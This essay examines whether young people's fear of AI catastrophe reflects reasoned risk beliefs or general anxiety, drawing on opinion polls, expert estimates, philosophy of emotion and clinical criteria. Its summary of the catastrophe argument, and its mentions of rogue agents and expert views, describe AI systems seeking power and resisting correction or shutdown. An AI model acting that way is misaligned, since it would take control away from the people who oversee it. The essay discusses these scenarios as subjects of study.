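# Whether young people's dread of AI reflects considered beliefs about risk or general anxiety

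## What young people say they fear about AI

AI dread is distress at the thought that artificial intelligence will kill, disempower or ruin humanity. It differs from more ordinary worries about AI, such as losing a job to it, cheating at school or giving up privacy, though one person can have both. In American polls a large minority of adults, and lately a majority, say they are concerned that AI could end or threaten human life, and many teenagers have given similar answers. The reasons for those answers are much less clear. A sixteen-year-old who says that AI is going to kill everyone may have weighed an argument. Or she may be an anxious person who would fear something else if AI did not exist, or she may expect the future to go badly in general, or have picked up the fear from friends.

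The right response to young people's dread of AI depends on whether it reflects considered beliefs about risk or general anxiety. Someone who feels the dread has to decide whether to keep examining the argument or to treat the fear like any other anxious thought. Reassurance doesn't address a well-founded belief, while reading more about AI may feed an anxiety disorder. Parents face the same choice, and also risk sending a child to a therapist for holding an opinion. A politician who reads that most of the public fears extinction needs to know whether this is a judgement about risk, which calls for AI policy, or a sign of poor mental health, which AI policy will probably not cure.

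### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who discuss AI often estimate the probability that it will cause such a catastrophe, and they call this estimate p(doom). Two people's estimates may not be comparable, because one person may mean extinction within ten years and the other may mean any permanent loss of control, at any time. P(doom) also doesn't measure how afraid someone is, since a person who puts the chance at 5% may be more afraid than one who puts it at 50%.

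Worry is repeated thinking about a possible bad outcome. Trait anxiety, which everyone has to some degree, is a lasting tendency to feel anxious across many situations. It is close to the personality trait psychologists call neuroticism. Generalized anxiety disorder is a diagnosis for excessive, hard-to-control worry about many things that lasts for months and impairs a person's life.

Researchers often measure anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test. People rate how often in the past two weeks they have had symptoms such as feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying or having trouble relaxing, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 21, and a score of 10 or more is a common threshold for further assessment. The test doesn't record what causes the symptoms. For example, one question is about feeling afraid that something awful might happen, and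 a teenager who feels this way about AI would score points on it, as would one with no particular fear in mind.

The argument for AI catastrophe is roughly this. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including AI research. Nobody can reliably ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. More money, computing power and influence would usually help it achieve whatever goal it pursued instead, and being switched off would usually hinder it, so it would have reason to gain power and resist correction. If it were more capable than the people opposing it, it might succeed. A related argument is that people could use powerful AI that obeys them to build weapons or seize control. Sceptics reject at least one step in the main argument. They may doubt that systems will become that capable, that they will have goals in the relevant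 sense, or that people would fail to notice in time.

### Four explanations

Young people's dread of AI might be a considered belief about risk. Such a belief has definite content, rests on reasons or on the word of someone the person has reason to trust, and would change if the evidence did. A teenager can hold one without understanding machine learning, just as most people rely on trusted sources for most of what they know about medicine or the climate. If this explanation is right, frightened young people should be able to say what they expect to happen and why, and good or bad news about AI safety should change how afraid they are.

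A second possibility is that the dread reflects general anxiety, and AI is mainly the topic that anxious people currently focus on. If so, people who dread AI should score high on measures of trait anxiety and on the GAD-7, and they should also worry about many other things.

General pessimism is the expectation that the future will be bad in many respects, not only because of AI. A pessimist can calmly expect housing, politics and the climate to get worse, so pessimism differs from anxiety, though the two are easily confused. If pessimism explains young people's answers about AI, those answers should closely match their answers about unrelated subjects.

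Finally, the dread may spread by emotional contagion, in which people take on a feeling because others show it, whether or not they also take on the reasons for it. If so, the dread should cluster among friends and followers of the same accounts, and many of those who have it should struggle to explain it. Contagion and testimony can both start with the same frightened friend, but testimony gives the listener grounds for dread only if the listener has reason to trust the friend on this subject, whereas contagion passes on the feeling without such grounds.

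All four causes can apply to the same person. An anxious student with a low opinion of the future might see a friend's alarm, look up the argument and find it convincing. No single cause would explain that student's belief. The mix of causes is bound to vary across a population. Because anxious people are sometimes right, explaining how people came to fear AI does not settle whether the danger is real.

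### Polls about catastrophe

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the largest number, with 73% of US adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A further 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes, so the subject was fresh in people's minds.

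That figure covers adults of every age, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fact about the young. An earlier survey allows a rough comparison between generations. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI in general. In Generation Z, defined as people born from 1997 to 2008, 35% were very concerned and 43% somewhat concerned, compared with 38% and 42% of all adults. Young adults were therefore about as concerned as adults overall. But the question wasn't about survival, and age groups could still differ on that.

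It is also unclear what threat people had in mind in September. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may be thinking mainly of terrorists, governments or the AI companies (74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders). That can still be a fear of catastrophe, but it differs from the fear of losing control of a machine.

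In an older series with stronger wording, the numbers are lower. YouGov (2025) asked American adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race on earth. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, when 16% were very concerned. The June sample was 1,112 people, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was of similar size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, about as large as the rise. A real increase is fairly likely, particularly as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later reported 61% among liberals, but the 2025 figures alone are weak evidence of one.

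The figures of 43% in June 2025 and 73% in September 2026 cannot show that the fear has nearly doubled, because the two questions were worded differently. Something can "potentially threaten" human survival without being at all likely to end it, so a person could reasonably be concerned about the threat but not much concerned about the end.

Results from other 2026 polls depended heavily on the question. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a survey in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But only 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June said human extinction because of AI was likely,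 according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Some of the gap may come from the warnings over the summer, and The Argument's poll covered registered voters rather than all adults. Still, far more people said there was a risk than said the outcome was likely, as one would expect if they were paying attention to the question.

The most direct figure for teenagers is now two years old. The Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, worked with YouGov to poll 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18 in late July and early August 2024, and TIME published the results. In the poll, 47% were concerned that advanced autonomous AI could escape human control. More were concerned about misinformation (59%) and deepfakes (58%), which are convincing fake images or recordings. And 80% thought it extremely or somewhat important for lawmakers to address the risks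 of AI, compared with 78% for social inequality and 77% for climate change.

These numbers warrant some caution. The groups behind the poll wanted politicians to act on AI, and one adviser on the questions, Sneha Revanur of the campaign group Encode Justice, looked forward to taking the data into meetings with policymakers. This does not make the results wrong, and YouGov is a regular polling company. But "escape human control" is a phrase from the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some respondents will have met it for the first time in the questionnaire. It also does not necessarily mean extinction, since a teenager might picture a chatbot that ignores instructions.

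### What young people bring up by themselves

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. When asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 26% expected it to be negative, 31% positive, and 34% equally positive and negative. Pew asked the 354 teenagers with a negative view to give their main reason in their own words, then sorted the replies. Of these teenagers, 34% mentioned overreliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity, 25% job loss, and 13% misinformation. Only 7% gave an answer that the researchers classed as AI being a threat.

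Seven per cent of 26% is a little under 2% of all the teenagers, or about 25 people. That is far below the 47% who were concerned about loss of control when a pollster named it for them. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. The 2% is surely too low as a count of everyone who has the fear, because Pew asked only for the main reason, and asked only teenagers who expected a negative effect overall. Someone who thinks AI will either cure cancer or kill everyone might well have ticked "equally positive and negative". But 2% is a better guide than 47% to how many teenagers have catastrophe as their main worry.

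The free answers also show that the categories overlap. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the report on the same survey, quotes a girl who feared that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans", which combines misuse and takeover. A 2023 survey of Americans aged 14 to 22, by Hopelab and two partner organisations, found fears of AI taking over the world alongside concerns about job loss, stolen intellectual property and privacy. *Teens are using AI, but are worried about what it means* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes a 17-year-old in the Center for Youth and AI's poll who did not want a world where "we're not needed anymore". That future might count as the ruin of humanity, and so as an object of AI dread, but a question about extinction would miss it because nobody dies in it.

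Another of Pew's results fits with the 2%. McClain and colleagues report that 26% of teenagers expected AI to be bad for society, but only 15% expected it to be bad for them personally, and 36% expected it to be good for them. A teenager worried about jobs or critical thinking could consistently expect harm to society but not to themselves, believing that other people will lose theirs, but this makes little sense for extinction, which would include the respondent. Either most of the gloomier teenagers were not thinking about extinction, or they had not considered what it would mean for them.

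British teenagers seem calmer still. The polling company Survation interviewed 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK in July 2026. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 66% were not worried about AI and 28% were. Among the worried, the main concerns were jobs (46%) and human creativity (45%), so each was a main concern for about 13% of all the teenagers. The teenagers felt most anxious about exams and grades (37%), and 77% felt positive about their future. The interviews took place before the September warnings and in a different country from the other polls. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a generation living in terror of AI.

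### The commoner worries

American surveys of older teenagers and young adults show a good deal more unhappiness with AI, most of it about work and thinking. The fullest is a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted from 24 February to 4 March 2026, which Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) describes as a web survey covering all 50 states and Washington, D.C. When asked how AI made them feel, 42% said anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). Over the previous year, excitement had fallen 14 points and hope 9, anger had risen 9, and anxiety had hardly changed.

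In Route Fifty's account, young people worry that AI will damage their thinking and their careers. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski had a working theory that the anger comes from students who have paid for four years of college and now see their industry disrupted. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter piece on the same data, notes that people aged 14 to 21 use AI more than those aged 22 and over and are less anxious about it, which fits his theory quite well. Young people in the newsletter's own circle talked about the "death of the dream job", the water that data centres use, and no longer knowing which ideas were theirs. One 19-year-old called AI "the best weapon against humanity", but did so while complaining about data and resources.

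Other surveys agree about what comes first. Loss of critical thinking was the top fear in Family Online Safety Institute's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), a study of 1,000 American AI users aged 15 to 18. Among adults under 30, 73% expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to Pew figures in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). In the survey for Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ran from mid-June to mid-July, 69% of those aged 18 to 29 expected AI to harm employment, 72% privacy, and 67% the environment. (There were only 213 people in this age group, so each figure could be off by eight or nine points.)

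Young adults have also become more negative about AI as a whole. In a separate survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Concern is also still rising among under-30s in the yearly series from Pew Research Center (2026). These figures mostly reflect concerns about jobs, schoolwork and data centres, though they could be misreported as evidence that young people fear extinction.

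When pollsters ask about catastrophe and more common worries on the same scale, catastrophe ranks well down the list. In June 2025, YouGov found that 16% of adults were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 50% for dependence on technology, and 49% for the loss of human creativity and drive.

### What "concerned" means

A person has AI dread only if they feel distress about catastrophe. Quinnipiac's pollsters asked about catastrophe, but they asked whether people were "concerned", which need not mean distressed. Gallup's pollsters asked about feelings but not what the feelings were about, so the 42% who are anxious may be anxious about their coursework. Neither number is an estimate of how many people have AI dread, and multiplying them would not produce one.

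"Concerned" can mean anything from slightly worried to very worried. In a summer 2026 poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, reported in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, but only 40% were "extremely" concerned. Nearly everyone will say they are concerned about something obviously bad, such as human extinction. In the same poll, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

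The Argument's poll of voters gives a rough idea of how much expecting extinction from AI affects people's priorities. In the poll, 27% of voters thought such an extinction likely, and Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought so but did not put AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among all other voters, the share who put AI in their top two was about 5%. Rounding makes both figures shaky, but people who said that AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue. Some of them may think that politicians can do nothing about it, be more worried about next month's rent, or be frightened without wanting to vote on it. But a good number must have given an answer that they seldom think about in daily life.

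The same gap between expecting harm and worrying about it appears with jobs, where the danger is nearer and easier to imagine. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 69% of young adults expected AI to be bad for employment. A few months earlier, only 29% had been worried about losing their own job or hours to it, and 10% had been very worried.

None of this makes poll answers meaningless. Annenberg's researchers interviewed most of the same adults twice, about four months apart, and their answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. People who answered at random would not manage that. They have attitudes to AI, and reasonably stable ones. (Whether answers about extinction are as stable is another matter, since most people have had less practice at thinking about it.)

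A young person who tells pollsters she is "somewhat concerned" about AI and human survival may have thought about it only for the few seconds it took to answer. She may believe the chance of extinction is one in ten and want strict laws, but feel fine. Or she may have stopped sleeping properly and be unsure whether there is any point in applying to university. The pollsters gave her a choice between "very" and "somewhat" concerned, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A clinician trying to tell them apart would ask how often the thought comes, how long it lasts, and what it stops her from doing.

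## What makes dread a considered response to risk

Dread combines a belief about what may happen with a feeling about it. Either can be reasonable when the other isn't, so they need separate standards. A student might hold a careful belief about the risk but feel far more afraid than it warrants, or her fear might be roughly proportionate even though she can't give a reason for it. A clinician who asks about sleep and university applications can learn how badly the thought of AI catastrophe affects a young person, but not whether she has good grounds for her dread.

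### Marks of a considered belief

The first sign of considered dread is definite content. "AI will kill everyone" doesn't specify whether a machine or a person using one does the killing, or when. The content doesn't have to be detailed, since someone can sensibly expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which move will beat her. But a young person who dreads AI should be able to say what would count as her fear not coming true. Plenty of adults would struggle to do this too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that even insiders don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

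A considered belief also rests on reasons or on trusted testimony, but the bar shouldn't be too high. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the step in the argument about gaining power and resisting correction. If most of these experts can't explain the term, a sixteen-year-old shouldn't have to, though she should be able to put the idea, or something like it, in her own words.

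The experts Field surveyed also disagreed about the steps of the argument. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages are rough. A student who can say which of these claims she accepts, and why, has reasons in the relevant sense, even if they are not very good.

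Students who rely on testimony have to decide whom to trust, and many will ask a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to estimate that risk. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers mostly echo what people have written. A student who asks three chatbots and gets "about 10%" each time has therefore consulted something closer to one source than three, and may wrongly infer a consensus.

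The third mark is sensitivity to evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested something close to it at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk, and then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after, 89 audience members chose a range for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people chose the same range both times. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% chose a higher range afterward and nobody chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one.

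That is roughly how people behave when the content of an argument affects them, because someone who already knows the argument learns little from hearing it again. But newcomers may also be more easily swayed by the mood of a room, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The evening also mainly tested how people respond to bad news. Someone whose estimate rises after every alarming talk and never falls after a reassuring one isn't sensitive to evidence, and one event with a pessimistic speaker can't identify such people.

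### What experts estimate

The fourth mark is a probability within a defensible range, and expert estimates are the obvious standard. The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, which set no deadline, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

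The result didn't depend much on the wording. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, researchers answered four versions of the question, and the median was 5% on all but one, where it was 10%. The survey's subject may have mattered more than its wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought they took the perspective of people who already believed in the threat. About one in seven of those invited took part. If researchers who shared Dietterich's view were more likely to decline, the published median is too high.

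In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. The teenagers in Pew's survey showed much the same pattern. A person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about something else, and this seems to be common among the people who know most about AI.

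The 2023 survey is now dated. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since become capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a panel of AI experts who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

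These numbers can't be compared with the 5% from 2023 to show a trend, because the questions cover different outcomes. The panel's question is about killing a tenth of humanity, which is a much lower bar than extinction, but it leaves out a future in which everyone survives and permanently loses control.

Definitions matter even more in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which covers a study of 272 experts. They judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts. The study counts losses of over 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths, so its results are less alarming than they first look beside the panel's forecast. A student who reads "experts say 10% chance of AI catastrophe in five years" and takes it to mean extinction has made an understandable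 mistake.

Some insiders give estimates of that order for extinction itself. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave this estimate for the next decade, after a colleague had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without a time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these individuals chose to speak out, their estimates show that some informed people hold such views, but not how many do.

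More discussion doesn't reliably close the gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI and worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone could favour that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, so the survey doesn't narrow the range of estimates.

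A defensible estimate for this century can therefore fall anywhere from about 0.1% to at least 50%. This makes the estimate a weak test of whether dread is considered, since a student who says 3% and one who says 30% both pass. A student who is certain that everyone will be dead by next summer fails, as does one who says there is no chance at all, unless either has an argument that most experts have missed. The judgment has to rest mostly on the other three marks.

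### When fear fits its object

Philosophers have a standard for judging feelings as well as beliefs. *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, distinguishes whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to have. Fear fits what is dangerous, as amusement fits what is funny. A joke can be funny even if laughing at it would be cruel, and fear can fit a real danger even if feeling it is useless or makes things worse. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that, because an emotion would be wrong to feel, it doesn't fit its object.

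Parents make a similar inference when they tell a child there is no point in worrying about AI because she can't do anything about it. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that there is no danger.

D'Arms and Jacobson argue that an emotion can fail to fit its object in shape or in size. Fear has the wrong shape if its object isn't dangerous, and the wrong size if it is stronger or weaker than the danger warrants. Given the expert estimates above, it is hard to say that fear of AI has the wrong shape, and nearly all the serious disagreement is about its size.

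In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth treats anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a possible threat, whereas fear responds to a clear and present danger. Anxiety pushes people to check, gather information and be careful. If Kurth is right, anxiety suits AI fairly well, since informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Anxiety is useful to a student if it makes her read both sides and form a view. It is harder to defend if it remains just as strong after she has read what is available. Nobody is going to resolve the uncertainty about AI soon, so she can't count on an answer to end her anxiety.

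### Why feelings follow probability badly

Fear mostly doesn't rise and fall with the estimated chance of harm, so pollsters can't rely on it as a rough measure of belief. George Loewenstein and three colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) and argued that people's feelings about a risk often differ from their judgements of it. Feelings depend heavily on how vividly people can picture the outcome and how soon it might come. In some of the experiments they reviewed, people waited for a possible electric shock. Their bodily arousal depended on how strong a shock they expected, but hardly at all on how likely it was, as long as the chance wasn't zero.

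Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a similar pattern in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), which asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing 20 dollars, the median answer was 1 dollar when the chance of the loss was 1% and 18 dollars when it was 99%. To avoid a painful but harmless shock, people would pay 7 dollars at 1% and only 10 dollars at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount by less than half. The choices were hypothetical and a brief shock is very different from human extinction, but extinction surely provokes more emotion.

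Some kinds of danger also frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic found that laypeople rated a hazard as riskier when it seemed uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic, a cluster of features he called dread risk. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. AI takeover wasn't among the hazards he studied, but it has nearly all of these features. It is also new and poorly understood, qualities that belong to Slovic's second dimension of perceived risk.

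People who picture an AI catastrophe would therefore probably dread it about as much at a 1% chance as at 20%, so the strength of a student's fear is poor evidence of how likely she thinks catastrophe is, and worse evidence of how likely it actually is. Conversely, the voters who told The Argument's pollsters that extinction was likely but ranked AI low among their priorities may never have pictured it.

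### A 10% chance, year by year

Feelings are a poor guide to the size of a risk, so it helps to compare the numbers with a risk people already live with. If a 20-year-old accepts Hubinger's lower bound, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and the danger is the same every year, her chance of surviving all ten years of AI risk is 90%. Her chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. By the same calculation, a 1% chance over ten years is about 0.1% a year.

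In the US Social Security Administration's life tables, a 20-year-old's chance of dying within a year from any cause is roughly 0.1%, with men well above that and women well below. In Britain it is less than half as high. If AI had a 10% chance of killing an American student over the decade, it would be about ten times as dangerous to her as all her other risks together. Even a 1% chance would roughly double her risk of dying.

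This makes the fear look reasonable, even at probabilities that sceptics might call small. But in the same life tables, Americans in their early sixties have a yearly risk of dying of about 1%, and most of them don't lose sleep over it. A student can believe Hubinger's number and still conclude that people live well at that level of risk.

The comparison is incomplete, partly because the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly over time. It would presumably grow as AI systems become more capable. The 2023 median of 5% has no deadline, so converting it into a yearly risk requires assuming one. If the deadline were 2100, the risk would be about 0.07% a year, a little less than the student's ordinary risk. The 2026 panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 under rapid progress implies a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 0.14%. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the student's own yearly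 risk from it would be nearer 0.014%.

The student might also reasonably fear more than her own death. When a woman of 62 dies, her children usually survive her, but extinction would kill the student's family, her friends and everyone else at once. Someone who isn't worried by a 1% risk to herself can reasonably worry about a 1% risk to everyone she knows. Permanent loss of control could be a disaster even if it killed nobody. The comparison with the life table is therefore best read as a minimum for how much fear a given probability would justify.

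### The debunking argument

People who doubt that the fear is reasonable often point to its origins instead of discussing probabilities. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out its general form: something explains why a person holds a belief, that explanation doesn't track the truth, so the belief is unjustified. Applied to AI dread, the argument has two premises and two conclusions.

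1. Anxiety causes the young person's fear of AI.
2. Anxiety does not track AI risk, because she would be just as anxious if AI were safe.
3. So her fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous.
4. So her fear is unjustified.

Premise 1 is probably true of some people, but "causes" covers two different cases. In one, anxiety produces the fear directly, and AI just happens to be in the news. In the other, an anxious student reads about AI because she is anxious and finds the argument for catastrophe convincing. Her anxiety still caused her fear, but by leading her to evidence, much as a hypochondriac's anxiety may lead him to get a scan that finds a real tumour. A correlation between anxiety and worry about AI wouldn't distinguish these cases or rule out the reverse, that dread of AI makes people anxious.

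Premise 2 holds for trait anxiety, which the student probably had before she thought about AI. It is less clearly true of her feelings on a given day, which may well respond to news. Those feelings may be like an over-sensitive smoke alarm, which goes off for toast but is still a little more likely to go off in a fire. An alarm gives no information only if it is equally likely to sound whether or not there is a fire.

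An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an anxious person would fear AI with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it were safe, and a calm person would fear it with probability 0.4 if it were dangerous and 0.1 if it were safe. An onlooker starts with a 5% estimate of the danger, which is odds of 1 to 19. Learning that the anxious person is afraid multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 and raises the estimate only to 5.6%, so that person's fear is weak evidence of danger. Learning that the calm person is afraid multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.1, or four, and raises the estimate to about 17%.

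Even if both premises were true, the first conclusion would apply only to the fear. The argument about goals and power, the researchers' estimates and the behaviour of current AI systems would be just as good reasons to believe in the danger as before. Finding out that a student is neurotic removes one possible reason to believe in the danger but adds no reason to believe in safety. Anyone who had estimated the risk at 5% without consulting her would have no reason to change that estimate.

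The step to the second conclusion is the weakest, because it works only if her fear rests entirely on anxiety. People often come to a belief for one reason and keep it for another, and whether the belief is justified depends largely on what supports it now. Treating her anxiety and then asking her again could show what supports her estimate. If therapy makes her less anxious and she still puts the chance at 10%, the estimate didn't depend on her anxiety. If it drops to almost nothing although she has learned nothing new about AI, it probably did.

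The cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who expects rain because of a dream may still be right. People who debunk a belief by pointing to its cause can accept this, since their conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. But they tend to move from "she only believes it because she's anxious" to "so there's nothing to worry about", which doesn't follow.

If finding a cause unrelated to AI risk were enough to dismiss a belief, it would also be enough to dismiss much of the optimism about AI. Temperament can make people calm as well as anxious, and some people who call the risk negligible have careers or investments that depend on AI.

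A version of the argument can still hold for an individual. If a young person can give no reasons, cites nobody she has grounds to trust, has moved from one fear to another for years and would stay just as afraid whatever the news about AI, then others can learn almost nothing about AI from her fear, and she has no good grounds for it. That conclusion depends on facts about her, so nobody can reach it about a whole generation without studying the people in it.

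### What counts as "excessive" worry

A clinician can't diagnose a young person's dread of AI as generalized anxiety disorder without taking a view on AI itself. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires excessive worry, which it describes as "out of proportion to the actual likelihood or impact of the anticipated event". To decide whether a student's worry about AI is excessive, a clinician therefore needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Two clinicians could hear the same student describe the same worry, apply the criterion correctly and reach different answers, if one agreed with the sceptical forecasters at 0.12% and the other with the concerned group at 20%.

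Having to weigh the impact of a feared event makes it even harder to judge whether dread of AI is out of proportion. Clinicians can judge whether six months of worry about a driving test is excessive because everyone knows roughly how bad it is to fail one. Nobody has a comparable sense of how much worry the end of humanity deserves, and even a small probability of an outcome that bad could seem to justify almost any amount.

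In practice, clinicians can assess generalized anxiety disorder without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The diagnosis requires worry about several topics, so someone who worries only about AI doesn't qualify, however bad the worry is. If a student worries just as much about exams, her health and her parents' marriage, a clinician can base the diagnosis largely on those worries, where the odds are better known. The clinician can also ask whether she is able to stop worrying and how the worry affects her life.

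Some evidence suggests that psychiatry could manage without the word "excessive". In *Should Excessive Worry Be Required for a Diagnosis of Generalized Anxiety Disorder?* (2005), Ayelet Meron Ruscio and colleagues used a large American survey to test the effect of dropping it. About 40% more people would have qualified for the diagnosis at some point in their lives. The additional cases were milder on average and had started later, but they still involved substantial impairment, and many of the people had sought treatment. So worry can disable someone even when it is proportionate, and a student whose beliefs about AI are correct may still need help.

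If clinicians assume that fear of AI is irrational, they will diagnose generalized anxiety disorder in more of the people who have that fear. A study will then find that people with the disorder are more afraid of AI, partly because of the clinicians' opinion of AI risk. The GAD-7 avoids most of this problem because it counts symptoms, although one of its questions is about "worrying too much about different things", which leaves respondents to decide how much is too much.

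### Three students

Three invented students, all aged 20, show how someone can meet some of these standards but not others. Nadia puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050 at 10%. She can explain why a system with the wrong goals might resist being switched off, and can say which step in that argument she is least sure of. She raised her estimate after last summer's reports of rogue agents and says she would halve it if researchers could reliably detect hidden goals. She sleeps well and is looking forward to her year abroad.

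Her belief has all four marks. She isn't distressed, so she doesn't have AI dread. Her calm isn't much evidence that she doesn't really believe in a 10% chance, because people's feelings follow probability only loosely. At most, she is less distressed than the risk warrants, as nearly all drivers are about driving.

Owen would give the same number and much the same reasons. He stays up until three most nights reading about AI and has stopped applying for internships. His belief is as considered as Nadia's, provided he revises it in response to evidence. One test is to ask him when he last read something that made him less worried. If he can't remember, or if he explains away every piece of good news, his belief lacks the third mark, even though he knows a great deal.

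If he passes, his fear is a considered response to risk, though people can still dispute how strong it should be. It is also doing him no good. If he has worried for months about his health and his degree as well, he may well have generalized anxiety disorder, and treatment could help him sleep again without changing his mind about AI. A therapist who tried to cure him by arguing his estimate down from 10% to 0.1% would be forecasting AI risk rather than treating his anxiety.

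Kirsty is frightened but can't say of what. When asked what she thinks will happen, she says it will all end badly, and mentions a video, then jobs, then a war. Her belief is too vague for any news to count for or against it, or for anyone to assign it a probability. She might have second-hand grounds for it if a sister who works in machine learning had told her something specific and she had forgotten the details. Otherwise, the debunking argument applies to her about as well as it applies to anyone.

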